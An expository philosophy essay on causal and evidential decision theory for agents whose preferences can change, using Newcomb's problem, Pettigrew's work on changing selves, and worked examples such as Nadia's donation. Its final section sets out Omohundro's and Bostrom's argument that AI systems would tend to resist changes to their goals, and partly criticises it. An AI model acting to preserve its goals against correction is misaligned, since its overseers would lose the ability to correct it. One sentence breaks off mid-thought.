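# Causal and evidential decision theory for agents that can change their own preferences

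## The two ways of computing expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure of their outcomes. The standard method is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the action's possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by how good an outcome the agent should expect upon learning that it takes the action. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by the outcomes the agent can expect them to cause.

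In the textbook examples, which concern money, exams and prison terms, the agent wants the same things before and after the choice. Other actions can change the agent's preferences. A person who enters a monastery or has a first child can expect to care about different things afterwards. A program with write access to its own utility function (which assigns each outcome a number representing how strongly the program prefers it) could change what it wants in one step.

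J. Dmitri Gallow gives a toy version in *Instrumental Divergence*. Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent, repeatedly presses one of two buttons. Its only goal at present is to press the left button as often as possible. But pressing the left button rewires Sia to want only right presses, and pressing the right button rewires it to want only left presses. Gallow concludes that Sia best achieves its present goal by giving that goal up. This is true for three presses. If Sia pursues whatever it wants at each step, it makes two left presses by starting on the left and one by starting on the right.

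CDT and EDT agree about Sia, because a press is evidence only of things it causes. Suppose we add to Gallow's case that only a badly built Sia would ever be willing to trade its goal away, and that the fault behind this willingness will spoil many later presses whatever Sia does now. Pressing left is then evidence that later presses will be spoiled, although it does not spoil them. This evidence counts against pressing left under EDT but not under CDT, so an agent deciding whether to change its own preferences may need to know which theory is right.

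### The form both theories share

Both theories fit one formula, which Gallow uses to state the disagreement:

EU(A) = Σ_w P_A(w) · u(w)

Here A is an action and w runs over worlds, meaning ways that things might turn out, each described fully enough to settle everything the agent cares about. P_A(w) is the probability of w on the supposition that the agent does A, and u(w) is the utility of w. To get the expected utility of A, multiply the two numbers for each world and add up the products. (An agent that may change has present preferences and later ones, and either could supply u. That is a separate question, and neither theory's account of P_A answers it.)

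The probabilities used to compute an act's expected utility must be allowed to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she may as well not study. She forgets that she is more likely to pass if she studies. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds numbers to the case. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead; failing is worth −8 after studying and −2 after fun. The expected utility of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

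Nobody in the dispute objects to this sum. Studying is evidence that she will pass because it helps her pass, so it makes no difference whether P_A represents the evidential or the causal relation.

### The evidential reading

On the evidential reading, the supposition that the agent does A works like a piece of information. The agent imagines learning that it does A and asks how probable each world would then be. This is ordinary conditional probability:

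P_A(w) = P(w | A) = P(w and A) / P(A), for any A with P(A) above zero

To evaluate an act A, evidential decision theorists rule out every world in which the agent does something other than A, then scale up the remaining probabilities in proportion until they sum to one. The theory goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Philosophers often call its expected utility "news value" because it measures how welcome the news would be that one was about to do A.

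One attraction of Jeffrey's theory is that it needs no account of causation, a notion that many philosophers have found obscure. Another is that the news value of an act A doesn't depend on how the agent divides the possibilities into states. For any set of states of which exactly one must hold, the news value of A is the average of the news values of "A and this state", weighted by the probability of each state given A. David Lewis, who rejected the theory, still called it "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical".

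An action can be evidence for an outcome without affecting it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, our evidence makes heads more likely on the next toss, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. When an action is related to an outcome in this way, computing expected utility with conditional probabilities lets the outcome affect how the action is rated, even though the action doesn't influence the outcome. Causal decision theorists call choosing on this basis "managing the news". Their complaint, as Gallow explains it in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, is that it favours acts that carry good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would.

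### The causal readings

In causal decision theory, the agent asks what would happen if it did A. Several philosophers developed ways to make this question precise in the 1970s and early 1980s.

The earliest proposal goes through conditionals. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the conditional probability of a state, given the action, with the probability that a certain sentence is true: "if I were to do A, this state would obtain". Such a sentence is a counterfactual, and philosophers write it A □→ S. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility" (1978). In their version, for outcomes O,

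U(A) = Σ_O P(A □→ O) · D(O)

where D(O) is how desirable the agent finds O.

The formula assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome would follow. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows what goes wrong when there isn't. Someone offers to sell you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so you would lose either $99 or $100. Suppose it is indeterminate how the coin would land if you took the bet, so that neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. Both sentences then get probability zero, the bet's expected utility comes out as zero, and the theory permits you to take it even though you are certain to lose money.

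Lewis avoided this in *Causal decision theory* (1981) by putting the causal information into the states. A dependency hypothesis, in his terminology, is a complete account of which of the agent's concerns its present action can influence, which it cannot, and in what way. The agent is usually unsure which of these hypotheses, K, is true. It works out how good A would be under each, and averages using its plain, unconditional confidence in each:

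U(A) = Σ_K P(K) · V(A and K)

Here V is Jeffrey's news value, so Lewis's theory contains the evidential one as a part. The causal element is the weights, which are P(K) rather than P(K | A) because doing A has no effect on which dependency hypothesis is true. In the form both theories share, P_A(w) becomes Σ_K P(K) · P(w | A and K). This gives the correct value for the bet on the coin, −$99.50, because the relevant hypothesis is only that the coin would have a one-half chance of heads. Brian Skyrms had reached much the same formula a little earlier, using states that specify the factors outside the agent's influence.

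Howard Sobel and the philosopher James Joyce used a third device, imaging. Conditioning on A throws away the worlds where the agent doesn't do A. Imaging keeps their probability and moves it. For each world W, ask what would have been the case there if the agent had done A, and shift W's probability to that world, or spread it over several worlds if there is no single answer. Write W^A(w) for the share that W sends to w. Then

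P_A(w) = Σ_W P(W) · W^A(w)

and the common formula applies as it stands.

Lewis thought the choice among these three formulas mattered very little. Rabinowicz reports in *Letters from Long Ago* that Lewis held that causal theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation", which Rabinowicz, a young partisan at the time, found too ecumenical. Armendt took a position in between, calling the theories very much alike in spirit but their differences philosophically significant. Gallow proves that the three formulas give the same number if there is always a determinate answer to what would happen under each action, and outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. Their results differ when the counterfactuals, or the chances in them, are indeterminate. An agent that knows what each available change to its preferences would lead to can use whichever formula it finds easiest.

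Gallow also argues against Brian Hedden's proposal to treat "counterfactual decision theory" as a rival to CDT. Gallow argues that all of CDT's founders relied on counterfactuals, and that even Skyrms, who distrusted them, accepted a counterfactual restatement of his theory.

The two kinds of expected utility in the title of Gibbard and Harper's paper are U, their own causal quantity, and V, Jeffrey's evidential one. Gibbard and Harper both defended U. Lewis also defended a causal theory, so a disagreement between Lewis and Harper is a disagreement within CDT. Jeffrey's 1965 theory is evidential, and Arif Ahmed is a recent defender of evidential decision theory.

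As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Gibbard and Harper defined U and V using the same assessment D of fully specified outcomes. An agent can therefore compute both without changing what it wants, and any difference between them comes only from the probabilities.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example used to distinguish U from V is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing, or nothing if it forecasts two-boxing. The agent knows all this. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and utility is proportional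 to money.

EDT uses the probabilities conditional on each choice:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher news value whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

The predictor's 99% accuracy doesn't affect CDT's ranking, because the prediction is in the past and nothing the agent does now affects it. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Then U(one box) is p × $1,000,000, and U(two boxes) is the same amount plus $1,000. Taking two boxes is $1,000 better whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the ranking doesn't depend on p.

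The table shows how each of the two suppositions changes the same starting beliefs. The agent initially thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two.

| World | Payoff | Starting probability | Conditional on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | $1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| One box, empty | $0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Two boxes, full | $1,001,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
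| Two boxes, empty | $1,000 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on one-boxing discards the last two rows and scales up the first two, which gives a 99% probability that the opaque box is full. Imaging on one-boxing moves the probability of each of the last two rows to the world with the same contents and the other choice. The large probability of "two boxes, empty" goes to "one box, empty", and the probability that the opaque box is full stays at 50%. One-boxing then has a causal expected utility of $500,000. Imaging on two-boxing instead gives $501,000.

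Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a clash between maximising expected utility and the principle of dominance, which says that an agent should take an action that is better in every state. The student who talked herself out of studying also relied on dominance, and she was wrong. Causal decision theorists have a principled reason to reject her argument but accept the one for taking both boxes. Studying influences whether she passes, while taking both boxes does not influence what the predictor did.

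The main argument for one-boxing is that the agent only wants money, and people who take one box almost always leave with a million, while people who take two almost always leave with a thousand. The main argument for two-boxing is that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so taking both boxes gets the agent an extra thousand either way. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds a variant in which a friend who wants the agent to do well can see into the opaque box. She would advise taking both boxes whether it was full or empty, so the agent knows her advice without hearing it. The chapter notes that there is still no consensus after more than fifty years.

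The problem can arise without a predictor. Two suspects in separate cells each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, each serves one year; if both confess, each serves five; if only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight. They are alike in temperament, and each is 80% confident that the other will choose as he does. Conditional on his own silence, a suspect should expect to serve 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years. Conditional on confessing, he should expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years, so EDT favours silence. But he can't affect what happens in the other cell, and confessing saves him three years if his partner confesses and one year if his partner stays silent, so CDT favours confession. The correlation comes from a common cause, a factor that influences both the agent's choice and the outcome. Here, that factor is whatever made the two suspects alike.

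Lewis's formula gives an exact test for when such a split is possible. Jeffrey's averaging rule holds for any set of states, so it holds for dependency hypotheses:

V(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) · V(A and K)

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) · V(A and K)

The two formulas differ only in that U weights each dependency hypothesis K by P(K), while V weights it by P(K | A). If learning that it does A would not change the agent's confidence in any K, the two theories assign A the same value. In Newcomb's problem, K includes the contents of the opaque box, and learning that it one-boxes raises the agent's probability that the box is full from 50% to 99%. In Gallow's original button case, K covers how the buttons are wired. Sia learns nothing about the wiring from its own choice of button, so U and V are equal even though every press can change Sia's preferences. When the hidden fault is added, K also includes whether Sia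 is faulty. Learning that it presses left raises Sia's probability that it has the fault, which lowers V(left) but does not change U(left).

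## Whose preferences judge the change

Lewis's formulas for U and V both contain V(A and K), which measures how good the agent considers the result. If the agent's view of what is good is about to change, neither formula specifies which view to use.

A job-seeker has two offers. Job A would leave her preferences as they are, and she rates it at 8. She rates Job B at only 4, but if she took it, she would come to love that kind of work and rate it at 9. We assume for now that the three numbers lie on one scale, though this is hard to defend. If she is certain of these outcomes and their effects on her preferences, each job leads to one world with probability 1, whether she conditions or images. CDT and EDT therefore agree given the same utility function, but she still has to choose which one to use. She should take Job A if she uses her present utility function (8 to 4), but Job B if she rates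 each job by the one she would have after taking it (9 to 8).

In their standard forms, both theories use the agent's present utility function. Later preferences count only as facts about the resulting world. The job-seeker may care about what she will want in ten years and whether she will get it. If she now hopes to enjoy her work later, she will assign some value to a world in which she loves Job B. Her present preferences determine how much, and the utility of 4 already includes it.

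The choice of utility function is separate from the choice of probabilities, which is easier to see when the change in preferences is uncertain. In this version of the example, only adaptable people would come to rate Job B at 9, and everyone else would still rate it at 4. The job-seeker is 70% confident that she is adaptable. Adaptable people are more likely to accept jobs like B, so learning that she had accepted would raise her confidence to 90%. CDT uses the 70% because accepting doesn't make her adaptable, while EDT uses the 90% because accepting is evidence that she is.

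| Utility function | Job A | Job B under CDT | Job B under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one she has now | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| The one she will have after choosing | 8 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5 |

If the agent uses its present preferences, both theories favour Job A. If it uses its later preferences, CDT still favours Job A, but EDT favours Job B. A philosopher can defend any of the four combinations of theory and preferences. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) is about which utility function to use, and it leaves the choice between CDT and EDT open because its argument doesn't depend on that choice.

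Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He had watched friends become parents and start to prefer time with their child to time with friends, and he thought his own preferences might change in the same way. He credits three earlier works with drawing his attention to the general problem: Edna Ullmann-Margalit's "Big Decisions" (2006), Krister Bykvist's "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), which he considers closest to his own project, and L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014).

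Paul's book adds a difficulty about knowledge. She argues that people can't imagine well enough what parenthood would be like for them until they are parents, so they can't work out how much they would value it. One response is to treat the later utility as another uncertainty. If the job-seeker thinks she is equally likely to end up rating Job B at 12 or at 6, she can use the average, 9. Paul doubts that other people's reports can supply such estimates. Even perfect foresight, though, would not settle whether the job-seeker should use the 4 or the 9.

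### Preference change and learning

A diner wants the oysters until the waiter mentions that they are a week old, and then she wants the soup. She has changed her mind about what to order, but she wanted a pleasant dinner without food poisoning all along. The waiter's remark changed her probabilities, not her utility function. Both CDT and EDT handle this kind of change without trouble.

In *Preference Change*, a 2023 overview of the field, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish fundamental changes in what a person wants from changes that happen because she has learned something relevant to what she already wanted. They note that some researchers, especially economists, have taken preferences as given and left how they form out of decision theory.

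News can also set off a fundamental change. Someone who loves parties may lose her taste for them for years after hearing that a close friend has died. The news caused the change but contained no information about parties. So we have to ask whether the information gave her earlier self a reason, in terms of what she wanted then, to rank the options differently, and not just whether it came before the change. The diner would have agreed in advance that she preferred soup to old oysters. The job-seeker already knows what Job B is like and what it would do to her, and she still rates it at 4.

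People's beliefs change over their lives too, yet few people worry about whether to decide by their present beliefs or their later ones. Pettigrew explains the difference by comparing a person to a group in which one member decides for everyone. If she uses her own probabilities after hearing what the others think, they may say she judged the evidence badly, but they all wanted the truth, and she did her best to find it. If she uses her own utilities, they can complain that she was unfair, because she gave no weight to what they want. Pettigrew thinks a person's present self is like the decider and her later selves are like the other members. He therefore lets the present self supply the probabilities but only part of the utility function.

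### Present preferences or later ones

Many decision theorists would judge the change only by the agent's present preferences. Yoaav Isaacs holds that an agent who expects its utilities to change should maximise expected utility by its current beliefs and current utilities. This is right if, on a natural view, decision theory is an account of how an agent should pursue its ends, because those don't include ends it has not yet adopted.

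Pettigrew objects that this makes the current self a dictator. She may never leave her present values behind unless leaving them happens to serve those same values. The best reply, which he credits to Sarah Moss, is that her present utilities can already include as much concern for her later wants as she thinks they deserve. Pettigrew grants that this would work if a utility function were only a summary of her preferences among options. He thinks instead that utilities measure real strengths of desire, which differ from one time to another, and that she needs a further function, built out of these, for making decisions. I don't think

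A defender of present preferences can answer that their desires do have real strengths, and that the ones they have now are the ones to act on. Pettigrew's argument doesn't make that answer irrational. He shows that there is a choice to make, and his case against making it this way rests on the charge that it is a dictatorship of present preferences.

One reason to use only the later preferences is that the later self has to live with the result. Pettigrew's character Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it at ninety, so he should keep his money. When only enjoyment is at stake, almost everyone defers to the later self.

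Judging a change by the later preferences is harder to accept for deeper values. By that standard, a pill that made the job-seeker love counting blades of grass and rate a life spent doing it at 10 would beat both jobs. Similarly, a machine that scored the future by its later utilities could do best by rewriting them. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one would happily swap that value for any other that was easier to satisfy. A defender of later preferences can reply that present values may be parochial and that people need some way to outgrow them. That is a good reason to give later preferences some weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring present ones.

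People often defer to their later preferences by reasoning "I'll be glad I did it", which the philosopher Elizabeth Harman has criticised. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. If she does conceive now, she will be glad she did, because she will love that particular child and prefer having had it to having had any other, but she should still wait.

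Besides ignoring her present preferences, this reasoning makes the wrong comparison. Suppose the job-seeker, once settled in Job B, would rate Job A at 3. Then she would be glad of either choice, because she would prefer Job A by 8 to 4 after taking it and Job B by 9 to 3 after taking that. The useful comparison is between the 9 and the 8, her ratings of each job after taking it. Pettigrew makes the point with two menus. The first gives you a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then serves you the sorbet. The second gives you a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and then serves you the chocolate. You should choose the first menu, even though you would prefer chocolate after taking either pill.

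### Looking for a utility function that stays fixed

If something deeper than the job-seeker's preferences stayed the same throughout, she could judge both jobs by that. This sometimes happens. Suppose you like lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and on Monday a friend offers to bring you one of them on Friday. You should ask for the chocolate, because you want the pleasure of eating something nice on both days, and only the flavour that gives you that pleasure changes. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker used a similar strategy in 1977 to explain addiction and the effects of advertising without supposing that anyone's underlying tastes change.

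For careers and children it is much less clear what the constant thing would be. Pettigrew thinks the most natural candidate is getting what one endorses at the time, with each moment of a life scored by the preferences the person has at that moment. On this scoring, Job B wins by 9 to 8 once the change has happened, and would win however drastic the change was. The scoring also goes wrong for Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel for as long as she is writing it and stops caring once it is done. She never gets what she wants while she still wants it, so the novel counts for nothing, though it seems reasonable for her to write it. A defender could let the self at each moment score the whole life instead of just that moment. The novel would then count, because the selves who were writing it valued its completion. But the selves would disagree about the same life, and adding up their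 scores would amount to an equally weighted average of changing utility functions.

The agent could also judge the change by her preferences about her own preferences. Someone may prefer to remain childless yet wish she preferred being a parent. Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to deciding by these second-order preferences. On this approach, the job-seeker would ask whether she now wants to become a person who loves Job B. It also fits Giang, who values only seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, and could come to do so by spending time with a more balanced friend.

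But second-order preferences can change too. A woman who preferred being childless, and approved of that preference, may come to prefer parenthood and approve of that instead once she has a child. Appealing to third-order preferences doesn't solve the problem, because they can also change. Even when second-order preferences stay the same, Pettigrew sees no reason why they should take priority. If what I want clashes with what I want to want, I could remove the clash by changing either. The best defence of giving second-order preferences priority is that reflection can expose real faults, such as circular preferences. But if there are no such faults, it is unclear by whose standards reflection would improve a person's preferences.

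The most ambitious proposal is that there is one correct utility function, and that a person's own utilities are her best estimate of it. Pettigrew calls this objectivism and says that Ralph Wedgwood defends something like it. Write OU for a candidate for the correct function. Then a person's utility for an outcome o is

U(o) = Σ_OU P(OU is correct) · OU(o)

Every preference change is now a change of belief. Effie, who is 20, gives equal probability to an army career being worth 9 and to its being worth 1, so she rates it at 5. By 30 she will have become 90% confident of one or the other, and will rate it at either 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks the two equally likely, so her expected future rating is also 5, and she doesn't have to choose between her present and future ratings. Pettigrew proves that the two match whenever two conditions hold. The first, called the Reflection Principle, is that a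 person's present probabilities are the average of the ones she expects to have. The second is that she takes the question of which utility function is correct to be independent of the other facts about the world.

The job-seeker violates this condition. She knows her rating of Job B will rise from 4 to 9. If the rise would come from understanding the job's value better, an objectivist should tell her to raise her rating now. If it would come from getting used to the place and its people, she can ignore the rise. In Pettigrew's parallel case, a man who has swallowed magic mushrooms knows that in ten minutes he will be sure he is floating in outer space, but this gives him no reason to believe it now.

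This solves the problem if objectivism is true. Pettigrew objects that objectivism needs far too many facts about value. Most people accept that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but the objectivist also needs a fact about whether studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much. A more modest objectivist could count several utility functions as correct, but then a person could move from one correct function to another and would again need to know which to use.

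### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person's selves at different times as a group and combine what they want. He compares the present self to the chief executive of a company who decides on behalf of all of it. Each possible state s includes a way the world might be, w_s, and the utility functions U_s,1 to U_s,n that the person has at successive times in that state. Her utility for the state is a weighted average of the ratings these selves give to that world:

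U(s) = Σ_i α_s,i · U_s,i(w_s), where the weights α_s,i add up to 1

She then takes the expectation of U(s) in the usual way, with her present probabilities.

For the job-seeker, leave out past selves and let λ be the weight of the later self. Job A is worth 8 whatever λ is, because taking it leaves her preferences alone. Job B is worth

(1 − λ) × 4 + λ × 9 = 4 + 5λ

This is above 8 only if λ, the later self's weight, is more than 0.8. The threshold is lower in Pettigrew's main example. Aneri now rates joining the police at 3 and working as a conservation officer at 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more and rate police work at 10. Joining scores higher if her later self has more than two-sevenths of the weight.

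If the job-seeker thinks Job B would change her with probability p, the job's value becomes 4 + 5pλ. CDT and EDT can differ on p, as they did on whether she was adaptable, but neither determines λ. If λ is zero, their difference on p doesn't affect her choice.

The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, which Pettigrew bases on how closely each self is connected to the present one, an idea from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. One self can be connected to another by having benefited from its sacrifices, by sharing its memories and beliefs, or by sharing its values. The need for shared values counts against Job B, since the more the job changed her values, the less weight her later self would get. But she would also have many years to enjoy the job. If each year counted as a separate self of equal weight, with one year before the change and nine after it, λ would be 0.9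 and Job B would win with 8.5.

Critics can fairly object that the method turns the hard question into one of how to choose the weights. Pettigrew accepts that reasonable people may choose different weights. He could reply that any rule for this problem assigns weights, since using only present preferences amounts to setting λ to zero.

Pettigrew also concedes that his rule, unlike Jeffrey's theory, can rank the same two options differently depending on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. To fix this, he requires descriptions of the possibilities detailed enough to include everything that any of the agent's selves cares about.

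### Putting two selves on one scale

The averages make sense only if the 9 and the 4 are on the same scale. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change its preferences, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. If we halve all the later self's numbers, she has exactly the same preferences among outcomes and gambles, but she now rates Job B at 4.5, and no value of λ makes it win.

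We can measure a single self's utilities by her preferences among gambles. If we assign 0 to her worst outcome and 1 to her best, a third outcome has utility 0.6 when she is indifferent between it and a 60% chance of the best (with the worst otherwise). We can't use this method to compare one self's utilities with another's, a problem that R. A. Briggs raised in 2015.

Economists and philosophers face the same problem when they compare different people's utilities, and Pettigrew reviews their solutions. The simplest is to assume that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad and everyone's best equally good. But then a man who imagines worse and worse tortures raises his own utility for a lemon ice cream, because the ice cream is now further from the worst outcome he can imagine. John Harsanyi suggested asking whether one would rather be one person in one situation or another person in another.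 A would-be parent could ask this about her future self, but Paul argued that she can't imagine that self well enough to answer.

Jacob Ross, writing about uncertainty between moral theories, proposed lining up the scales by finding two outcomes that each have the same value for both parties. Aneri might say that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as much as she did before joining the police, but a complete outcome also includes her job, and her rating of every complete outcome has changed. The difference in value between chocolate and vanilla may have stayed the same, which would fix the size of a unit but not the zero point.

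For a fixed group of people, the choice of zero point doesn't affect how the options rank, because adding a constant to one member's utilities raises every option's score equally. But the self who loves Job B exists only if the job-seeker takes Job B, so adding 5 to all that self's utilities raises Job B's score and leaves Job A's at 8.

Pettigrew instead suggests that, after some time in Job B, the agent might judge that it has risen in her estimation by as much as the gap she used to see between it and some dream job. If she had rated the dream job at 9, the gap was 5, and Job B has risen from 4 to 9. Two such judgements, about different outcomes, are enough to fix both the unit and the zero. However, the later self has to remember how strongly she used to want things, and the earlier self has to guess what those judgements will be before she chooses. Someone who goes only by present preferences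 avoids these problems, because the 8 and the 4 come from a single utility function.

### Choices she will regret either way

Cheragh has been planning a great novel for five years. If she writes it, doing so will raise her literary standards so far that the novel no longer meets them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it. Pettigrew notes that Bykvist has a similar case about whether to marry. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call such choices self-frustrating.

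A rule that forbids any choice the agent will later wish she hadn't made would leave Cheragh with no permissible option. The other rules would each permit at least one. Suppose she now rates writing the book at 6 and not writing it at 4. If she writes it, she will come to rate having written it at 2 and not having written it at 3. If she doesn't, her ratings stay at 6 and 4.

She should write the book if she judges by her present preferences, which give writing 6 and not writing 4. CDT and EDT agree on this because writing would itself cause her standards to rise. If she judges each choice by the preferences she would have after making it, writing gets 2 and not writing gets 4, so she should not write. If she gives weight λ to her later preferences and 1 − λ to her present ones, writing gets 6 − 4λ and not writing gets 4, so she should write if λ is below one half. None of these calculations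 uses the 3 she would give to not writing after she had written the book, or the 6 she would give to writing after she had abandoned it, which are ratings of outcomes her choice would have ruled out.

Cheragh's regret also differs from the instability that decision theorists try to exclude by requiring a choice to be ratifiable. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is sure she will make it. Writing passes this test by Cheragh's present preferences, because she still rates writing at 6 and not writing at 4 when she is certain that she will write. She may dislike the prospect of regret now, which would lower her present rating of both options. But this would change her choice only if she minds the regret from writing at least 2 points more than the regret from not writing.

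## Where both theories advise keeping present preferences

Cheragh minded how she would later feel about her novel. More often, a change of preferences matters to people only because it would lead them to act differently. Nadia will have £10,000 to give away next year. She rates giving it to a clinic at 10 and giving it to an opera house at 2. The opera house has offered her a job, and she knows that a year there would make her love opera and want to give the opera house the money. She cares only about where the money goes, not about the job or about becoming an opera lover.

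If Nadia judges by her present preferences, she first predicts what she would do next year. With the job she would give to the opera house, and without it she would give to the clinic. She then scores the gifts by her present ratings, 2 for the opera house and 10 for the clinic, which favours turning the job down. She uses her future love of opera to predict what she would do, but not to score the gifts.

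If there is only a 60% chance that the job would change her, taking it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, and she should still decline.

### Why the theories agree

CDT and EDT both use the 60%. Taking the job is evidence that Nadia will fund the opera house only because the job might cause her to. The dependency hypotheses here are about how the job would affect her, and U and V are both 5.2 as long as her decision gives her no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

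The ranking can hold even if her decision is evidence about whether her preferences will change. Suppose that accepting, as in the job-seeker's case, would be evidence that she is adaptable, and would raise the probability of the change from 60% to 80%. EDT then values the job at 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, while CDT still values it at 5.2, and both figures are below 10. If the probability of the change is q, the job is worth 10 − 8q, which is never more than 10. This is because a later self with Nadia's present preferences will pick the gift those preferences rank highest, and a later self with other preferences can do no better, by Nadia's present preferences, than pick the same one.

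This argument assumes that Nadia will have the same gifts to choose from whether or not she takes the job, and that taking the job neither causes nor indicates anything else she cares about.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

In her forecast, Nadia assumed that next year she would do whatever she then wanted. This is called sophisticated choice. The agent starts with the last decision, works out what it will choose there, and treats that choice as fixed when it makes the earlier one. Gallow calls this the orthodox view. On the less orthodox view, resolute choice, the agent picks the best complete plan at the start and keeps to it, even if another action later has higher expected utility.

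Suppose the opera house offers to make a small donation to the clinic on the day Nadia starts work. She now values this donation at 1, and she is certain that the job would change her.

| Plan | Value by her present preferences |
|---|---|
| Decline the job, give to the clinic | 10 |
| Decline the job, give to the opera house | 2 |
| Take the job, give to the clinic | 11 |
| Take the job, give to the opera house | 3 |

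The best plan is to take the job and fund the clinic anyway. A resolute Nadia would do this, although by next year she would rather fund the opera house. A sophisticated Nadia expects to abandon the plan, so she compares 3 with 10 and declines the job.

She could also get the 11 by binding herself, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. If she signs an irrevocable pledge to the clinic before she starts work, it won't matter what she wants later. The pledge is worth signing if it reduces her payoff by less than 1. As Gallow points out, an agent that can bind itself behaves the same way as a resolute one.

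If Nadia takes the job intending to fund the clinic and then funds the opera house, the two views disagree about where she went wrong. A sophisticated chooser would say that she shouldn't have taken the job, but that once she loved opera, she was right to fund the opera house. A resolute chooser would say that she was right to take the job and wrong to drop the plan.

Resolute choice is harder to defend here than in cases where the agent's preferences stay the same. Someone who sticks to a training plan on a wet morning can remind herself that she still wants to run the marathon. Nadia would have to give up something she wants for the sake of something she used to want. Pettigrew's averaging rule might give her a reason to do so, because it can give weight to her past selves' preferences, but a defender of present preferences can't appeal to that rule.

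None of this depends on whether she follows CDT or EDT, since she can use either to calculate the expected utilities of her plans. Gallow makes the same point about his Pay for Ignorance case, where a sophisticated agent pays heavily to avoid learning a predictor's forecast.

### The argument that most goals give reason to preserve them

Nadia's reasoning would work equally well if she cared about lighthouses. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to behave alike in certain ways, including protecting those goals from change. He meant "drive" only as a tendency, but some critics thought the word implied human-like motivation. According to *Instrumental succession*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea in terms of instrumental values for a similar reason. His version, the instrumental convergence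 thesis in *Superintelligence* (2014), holds that some things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes survival, better cognition, technology, resources and keeping one's present goals.

The argument for the last item is that an agent that still has its goal in the future will go on working towards it, while an agent that has lost the goal will probably stop. Losing the goal therefore makes it less likely that anyone will achieve it, which gives the agent, by its present standards, a reason to keep it. Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. If both are right, we could expect a superintelligent machine to resist attempts to change its goals even if we couldn't guess what those goals would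 be.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a discussion of work by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, gives a stronger version of the argument. In this version, an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function, and can foresee which actions would alter it, would never choose one of those actions. This is too strong, because expected utility theory allows an agent to change its utility function and treats the change as one more consequence to weigh. If the opera house's donation to the clinic were worth 9 to Nadia, taking the job would be worth 2 + 9 = 11, and she should accept.

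Gallow has a similar objection to Bostrom's thesis. He thinks Bostrom assumes too quickly that an agent will rationally pursue whatever would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he probably won't try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Likewise, Nadia would benefit from the pledge to the clinic but shouldn't sign it if the lawyer's fee is worth more to her than the 1 she gains.

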